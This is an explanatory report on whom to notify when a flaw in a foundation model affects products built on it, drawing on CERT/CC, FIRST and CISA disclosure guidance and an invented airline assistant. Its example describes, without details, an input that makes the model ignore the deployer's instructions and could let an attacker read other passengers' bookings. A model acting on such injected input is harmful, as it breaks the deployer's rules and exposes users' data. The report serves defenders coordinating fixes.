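# Whom to notify when a flaw in an AI model affects the products built on it

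## Who is involved when a model flaw reaches a product

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains and many others build on. Most businesses that offer a chat assistant or a writing tool did not train the model inside it. They pay for access to another company's model and add their own instructions, data and design. This saves them a great deal of money. However, one defect in the model can appear in dozens of products and services, according to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a July 2026 announcement from Carnegie Mellon University.

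Such a defect is usually called a "flaw", which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or implicit policy about an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. This covers more than security vulnerabilities. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet.

Outsiders find many of these flaws but cannot fix them, so they can only report them. Whom they should tell depends on who can see the problem, who can act on it, and who will be harmed if nobody does.

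### An invented example

In this invented example, an airline runs a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about baggage and refunds, looks up bookings and can move a passenger to another flight. The airline rents the underlying model from a cloud company, which serves it under an agreement with the company that trained it. The airline added a connection to its booking system and a page of written instructions to stick to travel, never discuss one passenger's booking with another, and never promise a refund outside the published rules.

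A researcher finds that a certain kind of input makes the model ignore those instructions. The researcher tries the same input on the assistants of a hotel group and a parcel company, and it works there too. None of the three companies says publicly which model it uses.

The chain from model to user has four parties. The model provider trains the model, the hosting platform (here, the cloud company) serves it, the application deployer (here, the airline) builds a product on it, and the end user (here, the passenger) uses that product. Two other parties are outside the chain. The finder discovers the flaw, and the coordinator, a neutral body, passes reports to the companies concerned and helps them decide when to publish.

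| Party | Can see | Can change | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the training data, its own safeguards; customers' conversations only under some settings | The weights, by retraining; the filters around the model | Reputation and business across every product that uses the model |
| Hosting platform | Which customers run which model; the traffic, if it keeps any | Its own filters; which models and versions it offers | Customers who came for its guarantees |
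| Application deployer | Its own instructions, connected data, logs and complaints | Instructions, permissions, data access, the choice of model, whether the feature is on | Money, customers, legal claims |
| End user | The chat window | Their own behaviour; whether to use the product | Money, personal data, a decision based on a wrong answer |
| Finder | The behaviour, from outside | Nothing in the product; only whom to tell and when to publish | Time, credit, sometimes legal safety |
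| Coordinator | Reports from many finders; contacts at many companies | Nothing in any product; only who hears, and when | The trust of companies that cooperate by choice |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and runs its own website for them, while other companies build them into products such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they therefore need the version, the access channel and the user's location, as well as the model's name, to handle a report properly.

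### The provider and the hosting platform

Only the provider can change the model itself. If the model runs on central servers, a change can reach everyone quickly. *Other Roles and Variations*, part of a disclosure guide by CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), makes this point about cloud services in general. Because there are few separate copies of the software and few independent decision-makers, every system is sometimes fixed within minutes of a programmer's change.

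Historically, by contrast, a repair to one component of an Android phone might have had to pass from the component's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the network carrier before it reached the phone. CERT/CC observes that each added step makes the repair less likely to arrive in good time or at all. A model whose weights anyone may download is more like the phone than the cloud service. The provider can publish a better version and a repository can take down the old one, but neither step changes the copies that companies already run.

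Whether a provider knows when its model misbehaves depends on the contract. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several companies' models through a service named Bedrock, and its own pages conflict on who sees the conversations. AWS promises on a product page that Bedrock never shares customers' data with model providers. Its technical documentation describes a setting that lets Bedrock retain such data and share it with providers according to their requirements, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models. The documentation is probably current, since security analysts at Securosis wrote in mid-2026 that AWS had just abandoned its earlier blanket guarantee.

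Bedrock also has a setting under which AWS stores nothing durably and shares nothing with the provider. If the airline has chosen this setting, the provider never sees the conversations in which its model ignores the airline's instructions, and AWS has no record of them to check later. If someone used the same input a month before the researcher did, the only record is in the airline's own logs.

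### The airline and its passengers

The standard terms do not quite fit the airline. CERT/CC uses "deployer" for whoever has to install a patch, and its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls a company that uses another's faulty component in its own product a "downstream vendor". The airline is partly both. The glossary of CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has a third term, "supplier", for a party that is typically both responsible for investigating reports and capable of developing fixes or mitigations. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cyber-security agency CISA wrote with partner agencies, adopts that definition. The airline is responsible for its assistant but can provide only some of the remedies.

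The airline still has considerable remedies. It can rewrite the instructions, though that is the weakest option because the flaw is that the model ignores them. It can take away the assistant's permission to change bookings, or restrict it to the booking of the passenger who has logged in. The airline's own software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model does. The airline can also move to another model, though that model may have the same weakness. Or it can switch the assistant off and send passengers to the telephone queue, which is safe but expensive.

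The airline can't do any of this until it knows about the flaw. CERT/CC lists awareness as the first stage of a deployer's response, before setting priorities, testing and installation, and adds that the deployer needs enough information to act on. SEI's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* shows how one fact can change the urgency of a patch. Its sample decision table for organisations ranking their patches has four possible outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. If a system is open to the internet, the attack could be automated, and the stakes are low for safety and for the organisation's work, as with many customer-service assistants, the outcome is "scheduled", meaning the next routine maintenance, even after a method of attack is public. Evidence that attackers are using the method changes the outcome to "out-of-cycle", meaning sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary.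 The airline may already have that evidence in its logs but be unable to recognise it until someone describes what to look for.

A company can be held liable for its chatbot's errors, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022 when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's staff later said that they could not. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, explains that the tribunal found the airline owed its customer reasonable care over the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, and held it liable for the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. The note adds that the decision does not make clear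 whether the chatbot used AI. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, either, so the case is evidence about a deployer's liability for wrong answers and not about model flaws as such.

Moffatt also shows how little information an end user has. A passenger sees a chat window with the airline's logo. They can double-check an answer, keep personal details out of the conversation or stop using the assistant, but only if they have some reason to.

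### Disclosure, embargoes and fixes

In software security, the finder's task is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling those who can act on a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces CVD to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell, which the finder keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Along the way, somebody has to validate the report and develop, test, announce and install a remedy. In the diagram of who talks to whom in CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a solid line runs from the reporter to the vendor, and dotted lines run from the reporter to the coordinator and to deployers because those contacts are optional.

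*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, from FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, likewise describes the coordinator as an optional participant who can assist vendors and finders. The coordinator has more to do than usual when the flaw is in an AI model. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the SEI, told Carnegie Mellon University that a reporter may spot a problem in one model but is not looking across all the vendors and integrators that might share it. A coordinator can check for the problem across those companies and publish a notice that reaches others nobody thought to contact.

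The period of silence before publication is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines it as an informal agreement among the participants in a case not to publish information about a vulnerability until a later time. It is not a contract, so anyone may decline to join, or leave at any time. The main penalty is that others might not invite them into the next case. CERT/CC wants every embargo to have a definite end date and to last between a few days and a few months. It also wants as few participants as the problem allows, because an embargo is more likely to fail the more people join and the longer it lasts. CISA and its partners agree, and add that a long embargo may not reduce the risk, because attackers can find the flaw independently.

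That advice is hard to apply to a foundation model. For an ordinary program, the smallest group able to deal with a flaw might be one company and a coordinator. For a widely used model, it could be the provider alone if only a change to the model counts as dealing with the flaw, or several thousand deployers if cutting an assistant's permissions also counts.

People in this field stress the difference between a fix and a mitigation. A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes exploitation less likely or less harmful. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* says that a full fix is preferable in nearly all cases and that mitigation advice is at best a temporary answer. One of the SEI's examples of a failed mitigation is a firewall rule, which protects a system only until someone changes the rule.

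The airline can only mitigate the model's behaviour, and the provider often does no more than that. A filter that catches the researcher's input, for example, leaves the model as susceptible as before. Retraining is harder to classify as a fix or a mitigation. CERT/CC warns that a report often describes only one path to a vulnerability when there are others, and a model retrained to resist one kind of input may still fail on a differently worded one. A provider can usually show only that the model fails less often on the inputs it has tried, whereas a developer working with ordinary code can usually identify the faulty lines and show that they are gone.

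### Three places a flaw can come from

So far we have assumed that the fault in the example is in the model. It may be elsewhere, and who should receive the report depends on where it is.

If the harmful behaviour comes from the model itself, it will tend to appear in any product that uses the model, whatever the deployer's instructions, and only the provider can fix it.

The problem may instead come from how one application uses the model. Perhaps the airline gave its assistant access to every booking in the system when it needed only one at a time. Another company could run the same model with narrower access and have no leak. The airline can fix this completely on its own, and a report to the provider would achieve little.

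Or the weakness may be common to models from many providers, because they learned from similar data or by similar methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may transfer between models and systems and that several parties can help mitigate them. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a notice about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, can be made to misclassify a deliberately altered input. CERT/CC then had to work out whom to coordinate with. The inventors of the method could write another paper, but that would not fix any deployed system. The developers who use the method could do more, but nobody had a list of them or a way to tell which products were affected. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional approach, in which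 a product's vendor is best placed to fix it, may not suit some problems in AI.

In practice, a flaw can have more than one origin. The model's tendency to ignore instructions may be the provider's problem, while the airline may be responsible for the booking access that makes it harmful. The researcher's finding that the same input also works at the hotel group and the parcel company has several possible explanations. All three companies may rent the same model, they may rent different models with a common weakness, or they may have copied the same careless design. CERT/CC has seen the software equivalent of the last case, where one developer pasted the same vulnerable code into several projects. Some tests can help tell these explanations apart, but someone with access only to the three chat windows may not be able to run them.

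Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers came to them multiple times with flaws involving several developers, and mainly asked where to report them. The researchers often needed to report a flaw to several places, each with its own form and requirements. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a company that the finder does not notify may not learn of the flaw.

The researcher in the example knows the airline's name and can write to it today. The airline could cut the assistant's permissions the same day, but it cannot repair the model, and it may not think to warn the hotel group. If the model is at fault, the provider may be able to repair it, but the researcher does not know who the provider is. A coordinator might be able to find out, but that would take time. A public post would reach all of them at once, but it would also reach attackers. CERT/CC and FIRST have published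 advice for cases with many vendors, but most of it was written for ordinary software, and the researcher still has to decide whom to tell first.

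## What CERT/CC and FIRST advise when many vendors are affected

When a flaw affects only one company's product, the finder tells that company, but when it affects many companies' products, CERT/CC's advice depends on who has to write the fix. Its *Multiparty CVD* separates "vertical" supply chains, where one vendor writes the fix and the others pass it on, from "horizontal" ones, where every vendor has to write its own. A "vendor" here is whoever created or maintains a product, which includes the model provider and, less obviously, the airline.

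### Vertical and horizontal supply chains

In a vertical chain, many products share a faulty component. The company that maintains the component, which CERT/CC calls the originating vendor, writes the fix. The downstream vendors build that fix into their own products, publish notices and get their customers to install the new version. CERT/CC has coordinated cases like this for Microsoft's SQL Server database and for Oracle's Outside In, a library that other companies build into their software to read document files. Many users stay exposed while they wait for the vendor of the product they use to release the fix.

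The finder doesn't need to know about the component. In one sequence CERT/CC describes, the finder reports a problem to the maker of a product, and the maker traces it to a library and reports it to the library's developer. The developer writes a fix and releases it through the library's usual distribution channel. The product's maker and every other company that uses the library then integrate the fix and notify the public.

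The AI equivalent is one provider's model inside many products. If the airline, the hotel group and the parcel company all rent the same model, they are downstream vendors in a vertical chain and the provider is the originating vendor. One large difference from a software library is that a company renting a hosted model has nothing to integrate.

In a horizontal chain, several products have the same flaw but no common supplier who could remove it. The cause may be an ambiguous protocol, a design mistake that several companies made, or sample code that developers copied from a book or tutorial. CERT/CC says that such cases are rare. A 2002 case involving SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, is still among the most complex it has coordinated. In another case, CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps whose encrypted connections were open to interception, and coordinated with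 thousands of vendors. Its spot checks suggested that many developers had made the same errors independently.

A flaw shared by several providers' models is a horizontal case, because each provider has to retrain or filter its own model. CERT/CC's notice on classifiers described an extreme example. Because companies train their models in similar ways, horizontal cases may be less rare in AI than in ordinary software.

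CERT/CC notes that in many horizontal cases, each originating vendor has its own vertical chain beneath it. If the airline and the hotel group rent different models with a common weakness, two providers have to act, and each has its own customers to consider. If the three companies instead copied the same careless design, each is an originating vendor and the model providers have nothing to fix.

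In FIRST's terms, an upstream vendor provides a product or technology that a downstream vendor uses in its own product, technology or service. Peer vendors are at the same level of the supply chain, either because they implement the same technology independently or because they use the same upstream technology. Two model providers are therefore peers, and so are the airline and the hotel group if they rent the same model. The cloud company is downstream of the model provider and upstream of the airline.

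### Telling the downstream vendors

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a set of "recipe cards", each with advice on one common problem. The card on downstream vendors is addressed to the vendor that originates the fix, so in the airline case the model provider, not the researcher, is responsible by default for telling the airline. CERT/CC says it is unfair for some affected vendors to get advance notice while others find out when the public does. It says the goal should be "to provide as much information as soon as possible to all ...".

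The originating vendor needs a way to reach downstream vendors. CERT/CC recommends a permanent channel, because setting one up in the middle of a case takes time and leads to mistakes. It also suggests that the originating vendor might extend the embargo so that downstream vendors can incorporate the fix before publication. This works better if the originating vendor knows who most of them are. But a longer embargo increases the risk of leaks. According to the card, getting every party to sign a binding agreement is often not feasible, which is a reason to keep the embargo short. CERT/CC doesn't offer a rule for weighing the extra time against the risk of leaks.

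If the originating vendor does not know who its downstream vendors are, publishing the flaw becomes one of the main ways to find them. Publication may catch them by surprise, but it should at least create a contact for the next case. CERT/CC considers the argument for a short embargo and wide publicity stronger when more users, or more important users, depend on products from unknown vendors. In December 2021, after a flaw in the logging library Log4j had become public, CERT/CC notified around 1,600 vendors, according to its technical documentation page *States*.

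An AI provider that sells access directly has an account for every customer and can write to all of them. If it sells through a cloud company, as in the airline example, the cloud company has the customer list. If it lets anyone download the weights, nobody has a complete list of users. Under CERT/CC's advice, the provider would notify its direct customers privately, ask the cloud company to forward a notice to the airline, and rely on publication to reach everyone who downloaded a copy.

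FIRST's guidelines, from spring 2020, focus mostly on preparation. Their practices fall into six groups: establishing processes and relationships, communicating clearly, building trust, minimising exposure, responding quickly to early disclosure, and using coordinators when appropriate. FIRST advises vendors to keep track of the outside components they use and to set up channels with upstream and downstream vendors in advance. It says communication can fail when a vendor does not know all its downstream vendors, fixes a flaw without telling them, or leaves them too little time before it publishes.

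FIRST also advises downstream vendors to stay on the version that the upstream vendor recommends instead of picking out individual security patches. For example, the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL fixed a bug in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had moved to the latest stable release were protected eleven months before companies that waited for a security notice. Staying on the recommended version would also help the airline, but a new version of a model may answer ordinary baggage questions differently, so the airline would have to test its assistant again after each update.

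When many vendors are affected and secrecy is hard to keep, FIRST says it is common for the finder or vendor to announce that a vulnerability exists before publishing the details. The announcement names the product, the worst-case impact and the place where details will appear, but leaves out anything that would help an attacker find the flaw. On 28 April 2016, the OpenSSL project announced that it would release fixes for several serious defects on 3 May. Users and downstream vendors had five days to work out which of their systems were affected and who would be on duty. A model provider could make the same kind of announcement. The airline would not learn what to look for in its logs, but it could have someone ready to restrict the assistant or switch it off.

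### When a vendor cannot fix the flaw, or will not

Suppose the researcher writes to the airline first, because it is the only company named on the website. The airline confirms the problem and traces it to the model. CERT/CC says a vendor in this position can either redirect the reporter to the originating vendor or act as a coordinator and contact that vendor itself. FIRST adds a third option, passing the report to an outside coordinator.

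For a model flaw, it seems better for the airline to report the problem upstream than to redirect the researcher. The airline knows who supplies its model and has a contract with the cloud company, while the researcher may not know the supplier or have an account with it. But this doesn't help the hotel group unless the provider or a coordinator looks for other affected vendors. FIRST treats it as a standard failure when a finder reports to one vendor and others with the same component remain unaware. It attributes this to finders not being able to see everyone who uses a component, and to upstream vendors sometimes not answering, which leads finders to contact a downstream vendor instead.

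A vendor may also review a report and decide to do nothing. CERT/CC considers this the end of the reporter's implied obligation to that vendor's process. The reporter can then drop the matter, publish, or ask a coordinator for help. FIRST notes that a vendor may refuse because it can't reproduce the problem, the fix costs too much, it no longer supports the product, or it doesn't consider the report a vulnerability. FIRST wants the vendor to publish an explanation of why there is no fix.

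This advice leaves a gap in the airline case. If the model provider declines to act, the airline can still remove the assistant's permission to change bookings. But CERT/CC's card for a vendor that declines lists only publishing or involving a coordinator as next steps, not writing privately to the downstream vendors. The guidance doesn't forbid doing so, and a coordinator could write to them on the researcher's behalf.

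Silence is harder to judge than refusal, so CERT/CC considers a vendor non-responsive only if the reporter has tried repeatedly to reach it, at least two weeks have passed without a reply, and an agreed embargo date has gone by. If the parties never agreed on a date, the test is six weeks since the vendor's last response. A reporter who then decides to publish should send the vendor a copy a few days ahead. If the reporter could never reach the vendor at all, CERT/CC offers the same two options, publishing or going to a coordinator. It notes that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after someone has published a vulnerability or two without them.

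A finder does not have to stay involved until the case is resolved. CERT/CC says that many vendors are happy to receive a report even if the reporter drops out right after sending it, and that a coordinator can take over some of the work. For AI flaws, Carnegie Mellon University describes a form on the FLARE-AI website that can send one report to the SEI, government agencies, hosting platforms or model developers.

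### Peer vendors at different speeds

In a horizontal case there are several fixes, and they are rarely ready on the same day. If Vendor A finishes first, releasing its fix immediately puts Vendor B's customers at extra risk, while waiting for Vendor B leaves Vendor A's customers vulnerable. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* presents the arguments for both choices and says there is no single right answer.

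FIRST warns that publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' components, which is part of the risk to Vendor B's customers. If one vendor insists on publishing faster than the rest, CERT/CC sees three options: shorten the embargo for everyone, tell the fast vendor later so that all finish together, or exclude it from coordination until publication. CERT/CC considers the last option nearly always the worst. Even so, coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they can't trust to cooperate.

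CERT/CC tries to get vendors to wait mainly by reminding them that this case will probably not be their last, and that a vendor that repeatedly publishes early is likely to miss out on advance notice in later cases. This should carry some weight with model providers, since there are few large ones and they can expect to be involved in future cases together. The threat of exclusion means little to an airline, which may take part in only one such case in ten years.

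Two of FIRST's examples show the harm in not telling peers at all. A flaw named httpoxy, affecting a common way for web servers to run programs, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times. Nobody investigated its effect on other implementations until 2016, when someone found attackers using it. That investigation led to 14 entries in the CVE catalogue. In the other example, one implementation of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, had a mitigation for a weakness in 1999. Many other implementations lacked it until a researcher demonstrated a practical attack in 2008, although people had stressed the mitigation's importance on public mailing lists.

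So peers may not act on a remedy even when information about it is public. FIRST chose these cases to illustrate its advice, so they can't show how often peers miss a warning. Still, they support telling each provider directly when the same input works on several models, because a provider that reads about a weakness in a competitor's model may not test its own.

### The six events in Vultron

CERT/CC has also tried to describe these cases formally. Vultron is a protocol it proposes for cases with several parties, so that each party can keep track of where it stands and exchange standard messages with the others. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, builds the model of a case on six events:

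- **Vendor aware (V):** the vendor knows that the vulnerability exists.
- **Fix ready (F):** the vendor has created a fix that someone could deploy.
- **Fix deployed (D):** the fix is running on the vulnerable systems.
- **Public aware (P):** the public knows that the vulnerability exists.
- **Exploit public (X):** someone has published a working method of attack.
- **Attacks observed (A):** someone has seen attackers use the vulnerability.

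A lowercase letter means that an event has not happened, and a capital means that it has. A case begins at vfdpxa and, if everything happens, ends at VFDPXA. Only 32 of the 64 combinations of the six events are possible, because a vendor cannot have a fix ready before it knows of the flaw, or deploy a fix before it is ready. V, F and D allow four combinations, from unaware to deployed, and the other three events allow eight (4 × 8 = 32).

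Each vendor has its own V, F and D events, while P, X and A apply to everyone in the case. Two model providers with the same flaw can be at different stages in fixing it, but once someone publishes a method of attack, it is public for both. CERT/CC treats a public exploit as making the vulnerability public almost at once, after which an embargo no longer matters.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of vendors. For one reporter and N vendors, CERT/CC estimates at least 40 × 3 × 16^N situations. The 40 is the eight combinations of P, X and A multiplied by five embargo statuses. The 3 and the 16 are the numbers of remaining states that the reporter and each vendor can be in, respectively. One vendor gives 1,920 situations. Six vendors, as in the disclosure of the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, give about two billion. Two hundred vendors and a coordinator,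 a case size that CERT/CC calls large but not atypical, give about 10^244. Most of these situations will never occur, but their number shows why CERT/CC wants software to help with the bookkeeping.

Householder lists twelve preferences for the order of events, roughly from the most desirable down. The first is that a fix is deployed before the public knows of the vulnerability. This requires a vendor that can update systems without any action by their owners, which Householder calls a rare engineering feat that many software supply chains cannot manage. The last, and the minimum anyone should hope for, is that the vendor knows of the vulnerability before attacks begin. Householder regards attacks on a flaw unknown to the vendor as a complete failure of the process.

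### The airline, with a hosted model and with downloaded weights

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* contrasts two ways of delivering software. With "shrinkwrap" software, the vendor and the deployer are separate, and deployers have to hear of a fix before they can install it. With software as a service, the vendor is also the deployer and can put a fix into use without telling anyone. A hosted model resembles software as a service, so its provider can routinely deploy fixes this way, while a model whose weights companies download resembles shrinkwrap software.

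| Event | The airline rents a hosted model | The airline runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | The researcher's report reaches the provider | The same |
| Fix ready | The provider has a retrained model or a new filter | The provider has retrained weights; a filter on the provider's own servers would not protect the airline |
| Fix deployed | The provider or the cloud company switches every customer to the changed model | Each company replaces its own copy |
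| Public aware | Can wait until after the switch | Normally has to come first, so that companies know to replace their copies |
| Exploit public | Does less harm after the switch, if the fix works | Endangers every company that still runs the old weights |
| Attacks observed | The airline's logs may hold the only evidence | The airline's logs probably hold the only evidence |

Suppose the researcher reports the flaw on 1 March and the provider of the hosted model needs three weeks to retrain it. The cloud company puts the new version into service overnight on 22 March, and the provider and the researcher publish the flaw a week later. In Vultron's notation, the case moves from vfdpxa through Vfdpxa, VFdpxa and VFDpxa to VFDPxa, the order Householder ranks highest. The airline's passengers are protected from the flaw before anyone outside the case hears of it, without any action by the airline.

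They were not safe between 1 and 22 March. If an attacker used the same input on 10 March to read other passengers' bookings, that should trigger the event "attacks observed". CERT/CC advises that evidence of attacks makes the embargo moot, and that everyone in the case should be ready to publish whatever guidance they have. But the evidence is in the airline's logs, and the airline does not know what to look for. The provider and the researcher would continue the embargo in good faith because the airline, the only company that could tell them about the attack, was not in the case.

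If companies have downloaded the weights, the provider may still have a retrained model on 22 March, but it can't install it for them. It has to publish the new weights and explain why companies should use them, in a notice that attackers can also read. This moves the case to VFdPxa. The airline then has to find out whether it runs the affected version, test the replacement and switch. If it adapted the old weights with its own data, it has to repeat that work on the new ones. The best outcome on Householder's list, deploying the fix before the public learns of the flaw, is practically impossible.

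CERT/CC's *Case State Model Definition* notes that many published vulnerabilities spend a good deal of time with a fix available but not yet deployed. It is easy to check whether one installed copy has the fix, but much harder to tell when thousands or millions of copies all have it.

The disclosure model also assumes that attacks fail once a fix is in place, but retraining an AI model does not guarantee this. Some customers may also remain exposed if the provider keeps older versions available for those who want stable behaviour. "Fix deployed" could therefore mean less protection for an AI flaw than for one in ordinary software, even when every customer has switched to the new version.

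### What the July 2026 joint guide adds

CISA, the NSA and the national cyber-security bodies of Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published their guide on 15 July 2026. It is mainly about how a supplier should run its own disclosure programme. For cases with many parties, it recommends coordinators such as CISA and refers readers to FIRST's guidelines, so it does not change the order in which a finder should tell people. The trade publication TechInformed points out that the guide creates no legal requirement and sets no single deadline for disclosure.

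The guide's advice to suppliers does affect a case like the airline's. It covers online service providers as well as software manufacturers, which would include a company that serves a model over the internet. Suppliers should avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which are fixes released without mentioning the vulnerability. The guide quotes CERT/CC's explanation that customers are far less likely to install a silent fix widely.

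That explanation fits downloaded weights very well, but not a hosted model, where the provider can deploy a silent fix to everybody. The guide's other reason, that openness about fixes shows accountability and strengthens customers' trust, still applies there. Disclosure also prompts customers to check for past attacks. In the March example, if the provider retrains the model and never mentions the flaw, the airline has no cause to search its logs for the attack of 10 March, and the passengers whose bookings the attacker read will not hear about it.

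According to the guide, a supplier's notice should ideally also include the affected versions, the remedy, whether attackers have used the vulnerability, and the "indicators of compromise", meaning the traces that an attack leaves behind. The airline would need those traces to examine its logs. When suppliers assess the risk of a report, they should not assume that customers have put the recommended protections in place. For example, a model provider should not rate a flaw as minor by assuming that every airline has restricted its assistant to one booking at a time.

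The guidance also advises suppliers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. An airline with no security contact on its website would probably receive the researcher's message through customer support.

### Downstream vendor or deployer

The AI industry calls the airline a deployer, and CERT/CC gives deployers a small part in disclosure. In CERT/CC's table of roles in each phase, the deployer's only task while others report and validate the flaw and prepare the remedy is to set its own priorities for installing fixes. It receives the advisory when the public does, then deploys the fix or mitigation. CERT/CC says most cases leave deployers who are not also vendors "entirely out" of the process, with occasional exceptions such as critical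 infrastructure. A provider that looked up "deployer" in this guidance could reasonably conclude that the airline should wait for the public notice.

The advice on downstream vendors is to give all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible, and to maintain a channel for doing so. Vultron's notation also distinguishes vendors from deployers that are not vendors. A vendor starts a case at vfdpxa, so the other parties can track whether it knows of the flaw. A deployer that is not a vendor starts at dpxa, so the protocol records whether it has deployed the fix but has no separate entry for whether it knows of the flaw.

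The airline fits the definition of a downstream vendor because it wrote the assistant's instructions and built the connection to the booking system. If it had bought a finished assistant from a chatbot company and just switched it on, it would be a deployer in CERT/CC's sense. The chatbot company would then be the downstream vendor, and the advice on early information would apply to it.

The line between vendor and deployer is not always clear. An older edition of the guide, on CERT/CC's website, counts companies that sell anything "as a service" as deployers, along with a company's own IT department and individual users. The airline is both a deployer and a vendor, and it would be a mistake to overlook its vendor role because the industry calls it a deployer.

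The airline is a downstream vendor, but an unusual one. In its card, CERT/CC assumes that many downstream vendors can't act until the originating vendor provides a fix, and it suggests a longer embargo to give them time to build the fix in. With a hosted model, the airline has no fix to build in. It can restrict the assistant while the provider works on a fix, but to do that it would need to hear about the flaw before the fix exists.

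## The case for and against telling deployers who cannot fix the model

The airline can cut its assistant's access to bookings the day it learns of the flaw, but it cannot repair the model. Whether to tell the airline before a fix exists depends mostly on how much harm cutting access would prevent and how much more likely a leak would become if every company in the same position were also told.

### Who needs to know

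The case for notifying few parties is that information is only worth sharing with people who can use it. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* applies this test to each party. The company that writes the fix usually hears early, because everyone downstream is waiting for it, while downstream vendors and deployers can hear later. Notifying more parties also takes longer and raises the risk of a leak. OpenSSL's developers explained in *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) that many companies would like advance notice, but that telling more of them takes more time, and they want to keep a flaw private as briefly as possible.

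One argument for telling deployers early is that some can limit the harm from a flaw even though they cannot fix the model. CERT/CC notes that coordinators sometimes bring in infrastructure and service providers early if those companies can put a mitigation in place before a fix is available. An airline with a product built on the model is in much the same position, and its logs may hold the only evidence of an attack.

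A provider deciding alone might want to keep a flaw in its model secret for longer than its customers would. The provider suffers when the public learns of the flaw, while much of the loss from an attack falls on the airline and its passengers.

On the other side, some embargoes on hosted models will be very short. If the provider can put an effective filter in place within two days, the airline's staff might not have decided by then who should read the email.

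### How likely a leak becomes

If each of n parties independently leaks with probability p during the embargo, the chance that none leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. CERT/CC works this out for a hypothetical value of p = 1/1000, and the table applies the same value to a model flaw.

| Who knows | Parties | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| The finder, a coordinator, the model provider and two hosting platforms | 5 | about 0.5% |
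| The same, plus 200 application deployers | 205 | about 19% |
| The same, plus 2,000 application deployers | 2,005 | about 87% |

As more parties are told about a flaw, the chance of a leak grows almost in proportion to their number at first and then levels off. The first 200 deployers add about 0.09 percentage points each, and the next 1,800 add about 0.04 each. CERT/CC describes the probability of a leak as growing exponentially with the number of parties, but strictly, the chance of keeping the secret shrinks exponentially.

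Having two thousand companies to notify is plausible. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors in the Log4j case and is reasonably certain that it missed more than a few. If each vendor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a group of that size would have an 81% chance of a leak. But the Log4j flaw was already public by then, so the count shows how many companies can depend on one component, not whether that many could keep a secret.

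### Whether parties leak independently

The formula assumes that every party is equally likely to leak and that no party influences another. An embargo that failed in October 2026 is a good test of both assumptions. It covered two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to Poireault (2026), *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to a PHP Foundation board member in Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. For 100 parties, the formula with p = 1/1000 gives about a 10% chance of a leak.

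The embargo was broken three times in less than 17 hours. Around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating on forums and social media, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. A forum user who had posted them later apologised and said they had heard from a contact and knew of no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Around 20:00, the security firm Calif, which had reported one of the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it, but copies spread. At 07:41 the next morning, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it more than six hours before the agreed time.

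The first breach clearly contributed to the third. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons for the third breach: how much was already public, reports of attacks, and how easily Chainguard had found the bug and built an exploit. A developer of LibreSSL, a library derived from OpenSSL, describes a smaller case in the blog post *regarding embargoes*. The developer saw OpenSSL's changes for the embargoed flaws in public and released LibreSSL's patches at once.

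However, the possibility that one leak sets off another changes how bad a leak is, not the chance of at least one leak, because there still has to be a first. A forum post with two catalogue numbers and no technical details might look harmless, but a day later anyone could download the fix and study it. A calculation that uses the chance of at least one leak should therefore count the harm of a leak as the harm of everything coming out.

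The assumption that every party is equally likely to leak is a bigger problem. The forum user was outside the embargo and knew someone inside it. As CERT/CC points out, each vendor usually involves several people, and a broader audience is more likely to include parties who are not used to handling embargoed information. An airline's customer-service department would be an example. If the 200 deployers each leak with probability 1/200 instead of 1/1000, the chance of a leak among 205 parties rises from 19% to about 63%.

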